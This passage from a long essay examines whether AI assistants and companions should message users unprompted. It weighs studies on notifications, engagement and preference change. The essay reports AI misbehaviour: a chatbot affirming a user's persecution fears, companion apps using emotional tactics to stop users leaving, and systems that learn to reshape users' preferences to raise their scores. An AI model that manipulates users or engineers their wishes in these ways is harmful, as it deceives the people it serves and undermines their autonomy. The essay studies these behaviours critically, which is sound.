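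The House text makes no exception for parental consent. Washington therefore rules out one reason for contact, no matter who agrees to it, and Feng and colleagues found that reason in companions but not in assistants. A greeting like Miru's after a long silence could well break the rule if it invited a child back for company, while a homework reminder probably would not. None of these laws limits when a companion may write to an adult, who has to rely on whatever settings its maker provides.

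## Do people's responses to messages differ from their considered judgements?

If people answered the messages they would approve of on reflection and ignored the rest, an assistant could satisfy both standards by observing how they respond. The choice between revealed and reflectively endorsed preferences would then hardly matter, so the dispute is partly empirical.

A gap between users' responses and their considered judgements also has to be large enough to change whether the assistant should send a message. In the example of the evening messages, the send threshold is 0.25. If users open 90% of a certain kind of message and later endorse 60%, the assistant should send it on either standard. If they endorse only 20%, the assistant should send it on the revealed standard but not on the endorsed one. For fraud warnings, with a threshold of 0.01, users would have to regret nearly all of them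 before the two standards led to different decisions.

Most of the evidence concerns phone notifications, social media and conversations that users started, so its relevance to messages from an AI varies considerably.

### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how people can use a product more while getting less out of it. They start with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

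The model represents each user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self that reacts only to the item on the screen and a reflective self that looks ahead. The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are what the person actually wants.

The user works through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v̄ on average to the reflective self and takes time that would otherwise be worth W. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Otherwise it gains nothing from further items. But with probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

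A visit therefore has a useful part and a wasted part. The useful part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the reflective self gains v̄ − W from each. The wasted part lasts another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W. The reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app at all if the total would be negative. The expected value of a visit, S, is

E[S] = max( (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), 0 )

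and the expected number of items, T, is

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

unless the user stays away, in which case T is zero.

Suppose W is 1, v̄ is 1.5, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The user looks at five items per visit on average and gains 2.5. The company then changes the content, and the average rises to six items. Several different changes could have produced that rise:

| Change to the content | Items per visit | Value to the reflective self |
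|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 |
| It stays interesting for longer (q rises to 0.83) | 6 | 3.0 |
| It becomes more moreish (p rises to 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| It becomes more moreish and each item is better (p rises to 0.5, v̄ to 1.9) | 6 | 3.5 |

The company can measure the middle column but not the last. If it assumes that longer visits mean happier users, it will be right in two of these cases and wrong in the third.

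If the company keeps making the content more moreish without improving it, visits get longer until p reaches about 0.71, when the user looks at 7.5 items and gains nothing. With any further increase, the reflective self stops visiting and use falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users. They prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that produces the longest visits is always worth nothing to the user.

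The company in this model wants its users to be happy but fails to make them happy because it misreads their behaviour, so removing the advertising that Tristan Harris blames would not solve the problem. But the model assumes that the two selves disagree and that the reflective one is right, so it can't be used to answer Watson's question about why one desire should have authority over another. It also doesn't estimate how moreish any real product is.

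### From staying too long to being called back

The model concerns when people leave an app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self alone decides to open it. Applying the model to AI-initiated contact therefore requires adding the assumption that a message can sometimes get the impulsive self to open the app.

If that happens, the user loses their main protection in the model. In the example above, content with a p of 0.75 would keep the user for eight items and leave them 0.5 worse off, so the reflective self would stay away. A message that reached the impulsive self would cause the visit anyway, and the company would record eight items instead of none.

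The model also gives a reason to discount prompted visits. Someone who opens an app unprompted expects to gain from it, even allowing for the time they will waste, but someone who opens it because of a message may not.

This extension suits companions better than practical assistants. A companion that texts a question starts a conversation with no obvious end, which could easily be moreish. A notice that the internet bill has gone up leads to nothing further unless the developer adds something, so p is close to zero and the main drawback is the interruption.

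### What happens when people switch notifications off

Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, reports on an experiment in which a notification disrupted people's concentration for about seven seconds. At 60 notifications a day, that would add up to seven minutes. According to the abstract of the study, *Attention hijacked*, the size of the effect depended on how relevant the notification seemed and on how often people received notifications and checked their phones, rather than on their total screen time.

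This gives a rough lower limit for c, the harm from an unwanted message in Horvitz's rule. It doesn't show that people would be better off without notifications, a claim several researchers have tested by switching them off.

*Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (Pielot and Rello, 2016) describes an early test in which Horvitz and Shamsi Iqbal asked 20 office workers to turn off their email alerts for a week. Most of them checked their email less often, and they knew the alerts were disruptive. But all of them turned the alerts back on afterwards, because they valued knowing what had arrived. They had tried working both ways, so their decision is fairly good evidence that they endorsed the interruptions, though some may have just gone back to a familiar setting.

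Pielot and Rello went further and asked 30 volunteers to disable alerts on all their devices for 24 hours. Each volunteer also reported on an ordinary day, and half of them had the quiet day first. The researchers had planned to run each condition for a week, but many of the people they approached refused to go without notifications for that long. Participants rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5, with these average results:

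| Statement | Ordinary day | Day without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| I felt distracted | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| I felt productive | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| I felt worried about missing notifications | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| I felt connected with my social group | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| I felt stressed | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Silencing notifications made people more productive and more worried but did not change their stress. Even so, more than half started to disable or manage their notifications more deliberately after the study. Two years later, the researchers contacted 22 participants who had planned such changes, and 13 said they had followed through completely. Their considered judgement differed from the settings they had been living with, but most wanted to silence particular apps or particular hours, and they tended to leave notifications on for apps that friends could use to reach them.

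Much of the participants' worry came from other people's expectations. One was afraid that friends would think her rude if she answered late, and another said that notifications from his boss needed an immediate reply. A user who misses an assistant's suggestion about a television doesn't offend anyone, so the anxiety in this study is weak evidence that people would be anxious without messages from an AI. It is stronger evidence where the assistant passes on messages from people, or where the user feels that a companion is waiting for an answer.

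Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016) had 221 people spend one week with alerts on and their phones within reach, and another with alerts off and their phones out of sight. Participants reported more inattention and hyperactivity in the week with alerts. The design can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of having the phone nearby.

The results that most challenge critics of notifications come from *Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 205 people. According to BGR's *Here's How Distracting Your Phone Notifications Really Are (According To Science)*, they were Android users aged 18 to 30, and half of them disabled notifications for a week. Software recorded their phone use. Those without notifications checked their phones as often as the others and spent as long on them. They felt no more productive, no less distracted and no more in control, and they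 were more afraid of missing out. The one benefit was that checking the phone felt less like a habit.

If notifications were the main thing drawing people back to their phones, use should have fallen. A week may have been too short, since the early effects in Meta's year-long test of fewer notifications later reversed. But this evidence suggests that someone who wants to use their phone less can't count on silencing all notifications to do it.

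The result also gives little support to the revealed-preference view, because it suggests that many visits after a notification, like those after Instagram's digests, would have happened anyway.

### Three deliveries a day

Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, tested batched notifications as a middle option between constant alerts and none. They recruited 237 smartphone owners in India, about four-fifths of them men, and observed them for a week with their usual notifications. For the next two weeks, an app delivered each person's notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or never. Everyone could still open any of their apps to see what had arrived.

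Delivering notifications three times a day worked best. On seven-point scales, people in that group rated their stress at 2.4, compared with 2.8 for those with normal notifications, and their mood at 5.8, compared with 5.4. They also concentrated better and felt more productive. But they felt more strongly that they were missing important notifications, at 3.6 compared with 2.7. Hourly delivery made almost no difference, except that people felt less interrupted. People who received no notifications also felt less interrupted, but they didn't concentrate better and were more anxious.

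People in the three-a-day group also unlocked their phones about a third less often than those with normal notifications. A company that judged the change by unlocks would have considered it a failure, even though users felt better. The researchers measured unlocks and mood separately, so the conflict between them doesn't depend on a theory of what users really want. The evidence on unlocks is weaker than the evidence on mood, because the overall difference in unlocks between the four groups fell just short of statistical significance.

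But when Fitz and colleagues asked participants several weeks later what benefits they had noticed, the participants reported noticing none of the effects that their daily answers had shown. This is a problem for relying on users' own judgement. Someone in the three-a-day group could have sincerely said that the new schedule had made no difference to them, and in that case their daily reports would be better evidence than their later reflection.

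Participants also greatly underestimated how many notifications they received, and they wanted about half as many as they thought they were getting. Suppose someone believes they receive 30 a day, wants 15 and actually receives 60. It isn't clear whether the assistant should aim for 15, the number they gave, or 30, half of the 60 they find excessive. To settle this, the person would have to see the real figure and reconsider.

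The experiment lasted only two weeks, and the researchers excluded 108 people who had completed too few of the daily surveys. They also compared many outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so a few of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They suspect that the group without notifications was anxious partly because participants couldn't change the setting, whereas people in the 2016 study by Kushlev and colleagues could turn their alerts back on. If so, control over the setting matters for people's feelings as well as their rights.

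The results support having an assistant group non-urgent messages into a few deliveries at set times. They don't show that people would want three digests a day from an AI, since most of the notifications in the study came from the usual mix of apps and people. The study's app also held back every notification, regardless of importance.

### Limits that people set for themselves

A weakness of regret surveys is that people give up nothing by expressing regret. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, looked instead at what people would do to restrain themselves. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

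A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. In most cases they couldn't override a limit once they reached it, and any change took effect only the next day. Nobody paid them to use the feature. Over 12 weeks, the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The researchers counted 78% of participants as having set limits tight enough to restrict their use and as still having such limits in the final weeks. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), a later summary for policymakers, reports that 89% used the feature at all.

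This behaviour reveals a reflective preference. Ruth's attempts to keep her phone in a drawer were the same kind of evidence, but this evidence comes from hundreds of people and includes a measured effect. It also shows that a person's behaviour can reveal conflicting preferences, since the same person may scroll past midnight and set a limit to prevent it.

Participants valued the limits, but on average not very much. They would give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of access, which is 20 cents a day, or about 55 cents for each hour by which the limits reduced their use.

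Allcott and colleagues also tested whether using the apps today makes people want to use them more tomorrow. They paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after they ended. Using an economic model that combined this persistence with the effect of the limits, the researchers estimated that people would use these apps 48 minutes less each day, a reduction of 31%, if they had no self-control problems.

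That figure is large enough to show that time spent is a poor measure of what people want, but it also implies that about two-thirds of the use would remain. If the same 31% gap applied to the 20 evening messages, of which the user opened 18, the user would be glad to have opened about 12. The estimate of p would fall from 0.90 to about 0.62, still far above the threshold of 0.25. The two standards would lead to different decisions only if an unwanted message did at least 1.6 times as much harm as a wanted one did good. This is only an illustration, since minutes on Instagram aren't messages from an assistant, but it shows that a substantial self-control problem may still leave many decisions unchanged.

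Some other results are less favourable to the critics. Harris's example of the photo alert depends on a user who expects to spend one minute and stays for 20. In the experiment, people who faced no limits underestimated their use over the following weeks by only about 4%, so most of them knew roughly how much time they would spend. Participants paid to cut back reported better concentration but showed no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

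The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, with people who had chosen to join. The surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and the researchers expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. The limits applied to time in apps, whatever had prompted people to open them. Someone might want to limit their time on Instagram and still want every notification from it.

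A message can help someone keep to their own limits. *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025) describes a study in which people received notifications showing how long they had used their apps. Their phone use averaged 41.4 hours in an ordinary week, 39.0 hours in the week with the notifications, and 42.4 hours in the week after they stopped. The effect was small and short-lived, but a company that judged these notifications by time spent on the phone would have removed them because they reduced it.

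But asking people what they want isn't enough to design such help. Peña-Albert and colleagues (2026) studied self-control apps and concluded that tools that adapt to users' behaviour are likely to work better than those that rely only on users' self-reports. Like the would-be runner, a person may say they are ready to change when their behaviour suggests otherwise.

### Tweets chosen by engagement and tweets people say they want

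Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two standards on the same people and the same kind of item. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for two minutes.

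Participants then saw both sets of tweets in random order. They said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The tweets the engagement-based algorithm chose were angrier than the recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, and they made readers feel worse about those opponents. Earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, but participants in this study didn't say they preferred the political tweets it chose.

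This finding concerns only political tweets, and it doesn't show that people disliked the algorithm's choices overall. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious with the algorithm's selection, but also happier. Milli and colleagues had expected it to reduce anger, sadness and anxiety, because a company needs people to come back.

The researchers also built a third timeline from the tweets each participant said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility but may have shown people more of what they already agreed with. An assistant that learned from such answers might similarly become more pleasant but stop mentioning things its user would rather not hear, including some that a good friend would probably mention.

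Participants answered the survey soon after reading each tweet, so their answers are stated preferences and not the result of long thought. But the question was about "tweets like it", so participants were judging a kind of content, which is fairly close to judging a policy. The study used the algorithm's choices to represent engagement and didn't record which tweets each participant would have clicked. Its main lesson for assistants is that the gap depends on the subject. People respond to political anger for reasons that don't apply to a reminder about a health permit, and a maker that measured only the average across all messages could miss a large gap in one category.

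### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

The evidence most relevant to AI assistants comes from conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for exchanges with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that might leave someone with false beliefs or value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their own values. Several of the researchers, including Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

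A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a typical example, a user repeatedly asked whether a neighbour or colleague was persecuting them, and Claude confirmed it with growing emphasis.

Sharma and colleagues studied how people felt about such exchanges using a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of each of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

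However, users rated conversations much lower than average when they appeared to have already acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. Many of these cases involved relationships. Users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

The researchers compared different conversations and didn't follow anyone over time, so the study doesn't show that the same people approved at first and changed their minds later. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so a thumbs down might have been for something else. And the researchers couldn't know how users would have rated a different reply. People who ask for a verdict on their partner may simply like getting one, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to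 defer to the AI.

The figures probably also miss a good deal of regret, because the researchers could detect it only if the user returned to the same conversation and told Claude. They would not have counted someone who lost a friend over a message and never opened the app again.

A thumbs up is a judgement, unlike an open or a reply, but quick ratings may still share the problems of engagement metrics. A "Was this useful?" button under each message would record users' reactions before they know how things will turn out. For a reminder about a fee, the reaction and the later view would seldom differ. But if an AI companion writes at night to say that a user's sister has been treating her badly, the user might answer gratefully straight away and think very differently of the message after the quarrel that follows.

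Waiting longer to ask users for their judgement doesn't always help. Conversations in which users had come to believe something false were more popular than average, and most of these users kept believing it. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result. If an assistant asked them a month later, they might well endorse what it had done. This approval wouldn't meet the reflective-endorsement standard, but neither the user nor an assistant that shared the false belief could tell that it was uninformed.

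Users had started all of these conversations. The study therefore says nothing directly about whether they would have wanted Claude to write first.

### Studies of unrequested messages from an AI

No published study appears to have recorded how people responded to a series of AI messages and then asked them to reflect on which ones they were glad to have received. A few recent studies cover part of this.

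*ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant that uses sensors to work out when its user might want help. Twenty participants rated the timing and usefulness of its unrequested help, mostly positively, but thought it shouldn't offer help just because a relevant object was nearby. Nine in ten had never used a proactive assistant, so novelty may have raised their ratings. The study measured participants' opinions of the help but didn't compare those opinions with how they had responded at the time.

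*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) measured users' responses to an AI companion's messages, but not their later judgements of them. The companion sent 428 messages on its own initiative, and users wrote back to 96 of them (22%) within an hour. When the companion was replying to something the user had said, users wrote back 73% of the time.

On a strict reading of revealed preference, people wanted the unrequested messages much less. That may be right, but the two rates aren't quite comparable. A person who has just written to a companion is holding the phone and has time to talk, while an unrequested message may arrive during a meeting. Some welcome messages, such as "good luck this morning", also need no answer.

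Replies are also ambiguous. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) uses about 1,800 real conversations to examine how people respond when an assistant proposes a way of proceeding. Of 179 proposals that could also have affected later exchanges, users explicitly agreed to 7% and accepted 54% only implicitly, by carrying on. Suppose an assistant mentions that it will send a summary every Monday, and the user replies with a question about something else. The log would show a prompt response even though the user may not have noticed the offer.

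To test this directly, researchers would need to record how users respond to each message and later, when they aren't busy, ask what they think of it. Researchers would also have to withhold some messages at random and show them to users afterwards, because people can't otherwise say whether they would have preferred silence. Messages about bills, news and companionship would need separate results, since the gap Milli and colleagues found for political tweets may be much smaller or absent for invoice reminders.

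## Does contact create the wish that it answers?

Whether we judge contact by what users respond to or by what they endorse, we assume that they had a preference before the message arrived. Regular contact makes that assumption doubtful, because the messages can create the wish they satisfy. Suppose an AI companion starts writing to a man called Leo at nine every evening. He didn't ask for this and finds it slightly tiresome. By the third week he picks up his phone at five to nine, and he feels let down on the one evening when no message comes.

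Horvitz's rule takes p, the probability that the user wants a message, as given. Suppose Leo wants 15% of the messages in the first week and 60% in the fourth. With a send threshold of 0.25, the early messages were mistakes and the later ones are justified, but only because the early ones led Leo to want more. An assistant that applied the rule afresh each evening would never have sent the first message. If its developer trained it to do well over several months, it might learn to send unwanted messages early because the later benefits outweigh the early losses.

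### A lifetime supply of a harmless drug

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described an extreme version of this in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, part of *Reasons and Persons*. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour, and you will always have enough of the drug to satisfy it at once. The injections are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

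Parfit supposes that you would refuse, and that if someone injected you anyway you would always regret it. But theories he calls summative imply that the injection makes your life better. They measure how well a life goes by adding up the person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracting the unsatisfied ones. If each morning's craving has a strength of 10 and your standing wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3 a day, then over a year the drug satisfies 3,650 units of desire and frustrates 1,095, a net gain of 2,555.

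Parfit found this conclusion implausible and preferred theories that count only global preferences, which are about your whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The wish for this morning's injection is a local preference. These theories give it no separate weight, because you already considered all those mornings when you decided that you didn't want to live as an addict.

A simpler repair would be to ignore any desire that a person would rather not have, such as the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Parfit rejected this because someone in agony desperately wants the agony to stop but would prefer not to have that desire. If the desire didn't count, the agony would not be bad for them. Similarly, if a user hates wanting company at midnight, the maker of an AI companion would be wrong to conclude that the user's loneliness doesn't matter.

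An open rate is a summative measure, since it counts local wishes as they arise and are met. A rating button under each message is not much better. Leo's global preference is about whether he wants to be someone who waits for his phone at nine. That goes further than approving a contact policy, which specifies only which messages he will get. He also has to consider what getting them will make him want.

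Parfit designed his drug to do nothing except create a desire and satisfy it. The messages Leo gets may also be funny, or take his mind off a bad day, so he could reasonably accept them and still refuse the drug. But the drug case still shows that when the same company creates a wish and satisfies it, a high rate of satisfied wishes is very weak evidence that the user is better off.

### Being glad afterwards

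Unlike the addict, who gives the same answer before the first injection and after the thousandth, Leo may change his answer once the companion starts writing. Suppose that three months later he says he is glad it did. This retrospective endorsement seems to be exactly what a defender of reflective endorsement should want.

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) notes that people routinely choose something because they expect to be glad they did, for instance when deciding whether to stay in and work or go out. This often serves them well, because the later self knows how things went. Harman argues that it can still fail, as when parents are deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they will come to love a person whose life has been shaped by deafness, and they will be glad things went as they did. Their gladness would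 be reasonable, but it wouldn't show that they decided correctly, because they would love the child they had raised whichever choice they made.

Parfit made a related point with a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. Suppose that, whichever you chose, you would never regret it. If a lack of regret proved that you had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. He concluded that we must also consider the preferences a person would have had after choosing differently, and how strong they would be. If you would be mildly glad to have gone to the party and very glad to have stayed in, staying in was better.

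So Leo's approval has to be compared with how he would have felt about the evenings he would otherwise have had. He might have joined a choir and been just as glad of that, but there is no way to check. Comparing the strength of the two preferences also favours whatever creates strong attachments, because people are very glad to have things they have become attached to.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. Rosemary Carter's "Justifying Paternalism" (1977) argues that a person's later consent can justify interference they did not agree to at the time. If a stranger drags a man out of the path of a van, the man may be furious for a moment and then grateful. But interference can also produce the consent, so if all later consent counted, successful brainwashing would be justified.

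Whether to count consent that results from an interference should depend on how the interference led to it. Excluding all such consent would exclude the man's, since he is alive to be grateful only because of the stranger. The interference led to his consent by showing him that there was a van. Similarly, when Ortiz was amazed by what a dot had picked out, that approval rested on the contents of the notifications, which anyone could check. Leo's approval may rest mainly on having come to need the sender. If so, it is only evidence that the messages influenced him, which we already knew.

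### Which of the user's selves should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts the problem into mathematical form. Developers usually train an AI system to maximise its total score under a fixed reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes. In this paper, the reward function can change with the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ denotes the scores the person gives in that state. The system's actions can change θ, so a person may score the same evening differently after the system has acted.

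Suppose Leo at first scores a message at −1 and a quiet evening at 0. After 14 evenings of messages, he scores a message at 2 and a quiet evening at −1 from then on. The companion writes every night for 100 evenings. If Leo scores each evening as it happens, the total is 14 × (−1) + 86 × 2 = 158. By his original scores it is −100, and by his final scores it is 200. If the companion never writes, his scores don't change and his total is 0.

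Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose scores the system should maximise. Applied to Leo, they come out as follows.

| Whose scores count | What the companion may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leo's on each evening | Write nightly, if it plans more than 21 evenings ahead | The companion gains by changing him |
| Leo's at the end | Write nightly | His earlier objections count for nothing |
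| Leo's at the start | Stay silent | He cannot change his mind, even for good reasons |
| Those he would have had without a companion | Stay silent, unless he would have come to want company anyway | The companion cannot help him become wiser than he would have been |
| Leo's on each evening, provided the companion doesn't alter them | Send only messages that leave his preferences as they would have been | Hardly anything may qualify |
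| Leo's tonight, ignoring the future | Stay silent, but send any message he would enjoy tonight | Later harm doesn't count |
| Those of one version of Leo, picked as the right one | Whatever that version prefers | Somebody has to pick |
| Those of every version of Leo | Act only if no version would rather have no companion | Often only silence qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to the first answer, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. They also consider a system that can permanently move someone into a second state of mind, where its average score would be higher than any it could earn by leaving them alone. They prove that if such a system plans far enough ahead, maximising the evening-by-evening score will always lead it to change the person.

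This complicates the argument that a company can correct the errors in engagement metrics by measuring for longer. A company that tested the policy on Leo for a week would count seven unwelcome messages and reject it, but one that tested it for a year would adopt it. Short tests can also mislead. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait raises a user's scores immediately and lowers them later, and only a system that plans ahead will avoid it. Facebook's year-long experiment with fewer notifications fits that pattern. Longer tests catch harm that users come to resent, but they can also favor a change that users come to welcome only because of the messages.

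The last row of the table is the researchers' own proposal. They call a way of acting unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(acting) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total by the scores of the person in state θ. Nightly messages fail because the original Leo scores them at −100 and silence at 0. A fraud warning passes, since both versions of him would want it. If several ways of acting pass, the system should choose one that it cannot improve for any version without making it worse for another.

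Carroll and colleagues think this test may be too cautious, since in many settings doing nothing is the only option that passes. That objection is serious for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people, but less so for unrequested messages. If the companion doesn't write, Leo can still open the app, so he loses much less from its silence than a pupil would from a tutor's. The test would still stop a companion from drawing out someone who would resent the first few messages but later value them, and be right to.

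Carroll and colleagues' mathematics also cannot show which changes are bad. In their main example, a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then wants more conspiracy theories. They point out that the influence can seem desirable if the story is different and the numbers are the same. Leo's numbers would fit a developing addiction and a developing friendship equally well, so deciding between them requires evidence about what such contact does to people.

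### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person may want something more and more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether friendly chatbots also increase wanting while reducing liking. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

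After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. To measure wanting, the researchers asked how sad people felt when conversations ended. This sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions and increased faster over the month. People who had talked to a warm version were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate trial of 1,506 people who each had only one conversation, warmth had no such effect a month later.

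Kirk and colleagues found that liking and wanting rose together in 45% of individual participants, while 23% came to want the AI more and like it less. They estimate that one extra person shows this second pattern for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one. That is about 4 percentage points, so most of the 23% would probably have shown it with a cold chatbot too. The estimate rose to one extra person in 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters, which is closer to how people use companions.

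Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sad when something ends. Kirk and colleagues also accept that growing attachment is not always worrying, since excitement fades in good marriages too. They are concerned that participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went on, and that a month of warm conversations made no measurable difference to their mental health or social lives. In Parfit's drug case, the desire also grows while nothing else in the person's life gets better. The resemblance is only partial, because the conversations lifted people's mood for a while and few participants were anything like addicts.

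Ordinary assistants may already be warm enough to have this effect. Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version, while the warmest put people off. Kirk and colleagues found that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the moderate one.

### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of similar length by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the trial, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for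 each person's starting levels.

The researchers did not assign the number of minutes, so this doesn't establish that chatbots cause loneliness, though it is often taken as evidence that they do. People who were having a lonely month may have talked for longer. Average loneliness fell slightly, but there was no group that used no chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT had any effect on it. Average dependence after the first week was low, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

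A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence on whether contact creates a wish for more of it. Before and after the month, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI, a human, both or neither.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
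|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the differences between the rows are good evidence that personal conversations caused the shift. Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, then talked for five minutes with a partner assigned largely at random. Of those who got the AI, 70% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who got a person. The effect held even for people who had originally asked for a person.

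So contact does create preferences, and quickly, but the experiments also suggest an explanation other than addiction. People who had wanted a human and got the AI came to rate its emotional support about as highly as those who had chosen the AI had expected it to be. They may just have found out that it was better than they thought, like someone who tries a mango and then wants another.

This explanation fits the decline in choosing a human less well. People who learn that a chatbot listens well have no reason to think worse of their friends, though they may have less left to tell them. At the end of the month, about three-quarters of participants still said they would choose a human, but Shi and colleagues did not record whom they actually turned to.

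Another of their results is relevant to unsolicited messages. Participants rated the AI better than a human stranger on every measure only if they had chosen the AI. Those who had wanted a human rated it less favourably, although a language model scored its replies to them as just as empathetic. A companion's kind words may similarly be worth less to a user who didn't seek them out, even if they make the user want more.

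### Replies to a goodbye

Some companion apps create a wish to stay within a single message. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in short conversations with six companion apps, say goodbye, and record the answer, collecting 200 answers from each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the answers used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker presents as a wellness product, never used such a tactic.

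The researchers then tested such answers on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.2 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read that the companion had one more thing to say before they went sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. People stayed for 63 seconds after an answer that described the companion grabbing them by the arm.

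Here the user has just said they want to leave. The "one more thing" creates a curiosity that the next message satisfies. De Freitas and colleagues confirmed in a second experiment that this answer made people more curious but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. They also read conversations in which people stayed after one of these answers, and found that 75% had repeated that they wanted to go. Many were just being polite to the software. A company that counts messages sent after a goodbye would take these replies as evidence that people wanted to talk.

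The tactic that works best, the "one more thing" answer, may not make users leave. De Freitas and colleagues showed each of 1,137 people one of the exchanges and asked how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied that way. On a 100-point scale, the pretended grab scored 74, a neutral farewell 46, and the "one more thing" answer 43, no worse than the neutral one. Participants were judging an imaginary app from two lines of text, and someone who met the trick every night would probably tire of it. But the result gives little reason to hope that manipulative companions will drive their users away.

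All of these tactics worked on people already in a conversation. A notification reading "I've been thinking about something you said" could create the same sort of curiosity in someone who was not thinking about the companion.

### Who starts the conversation

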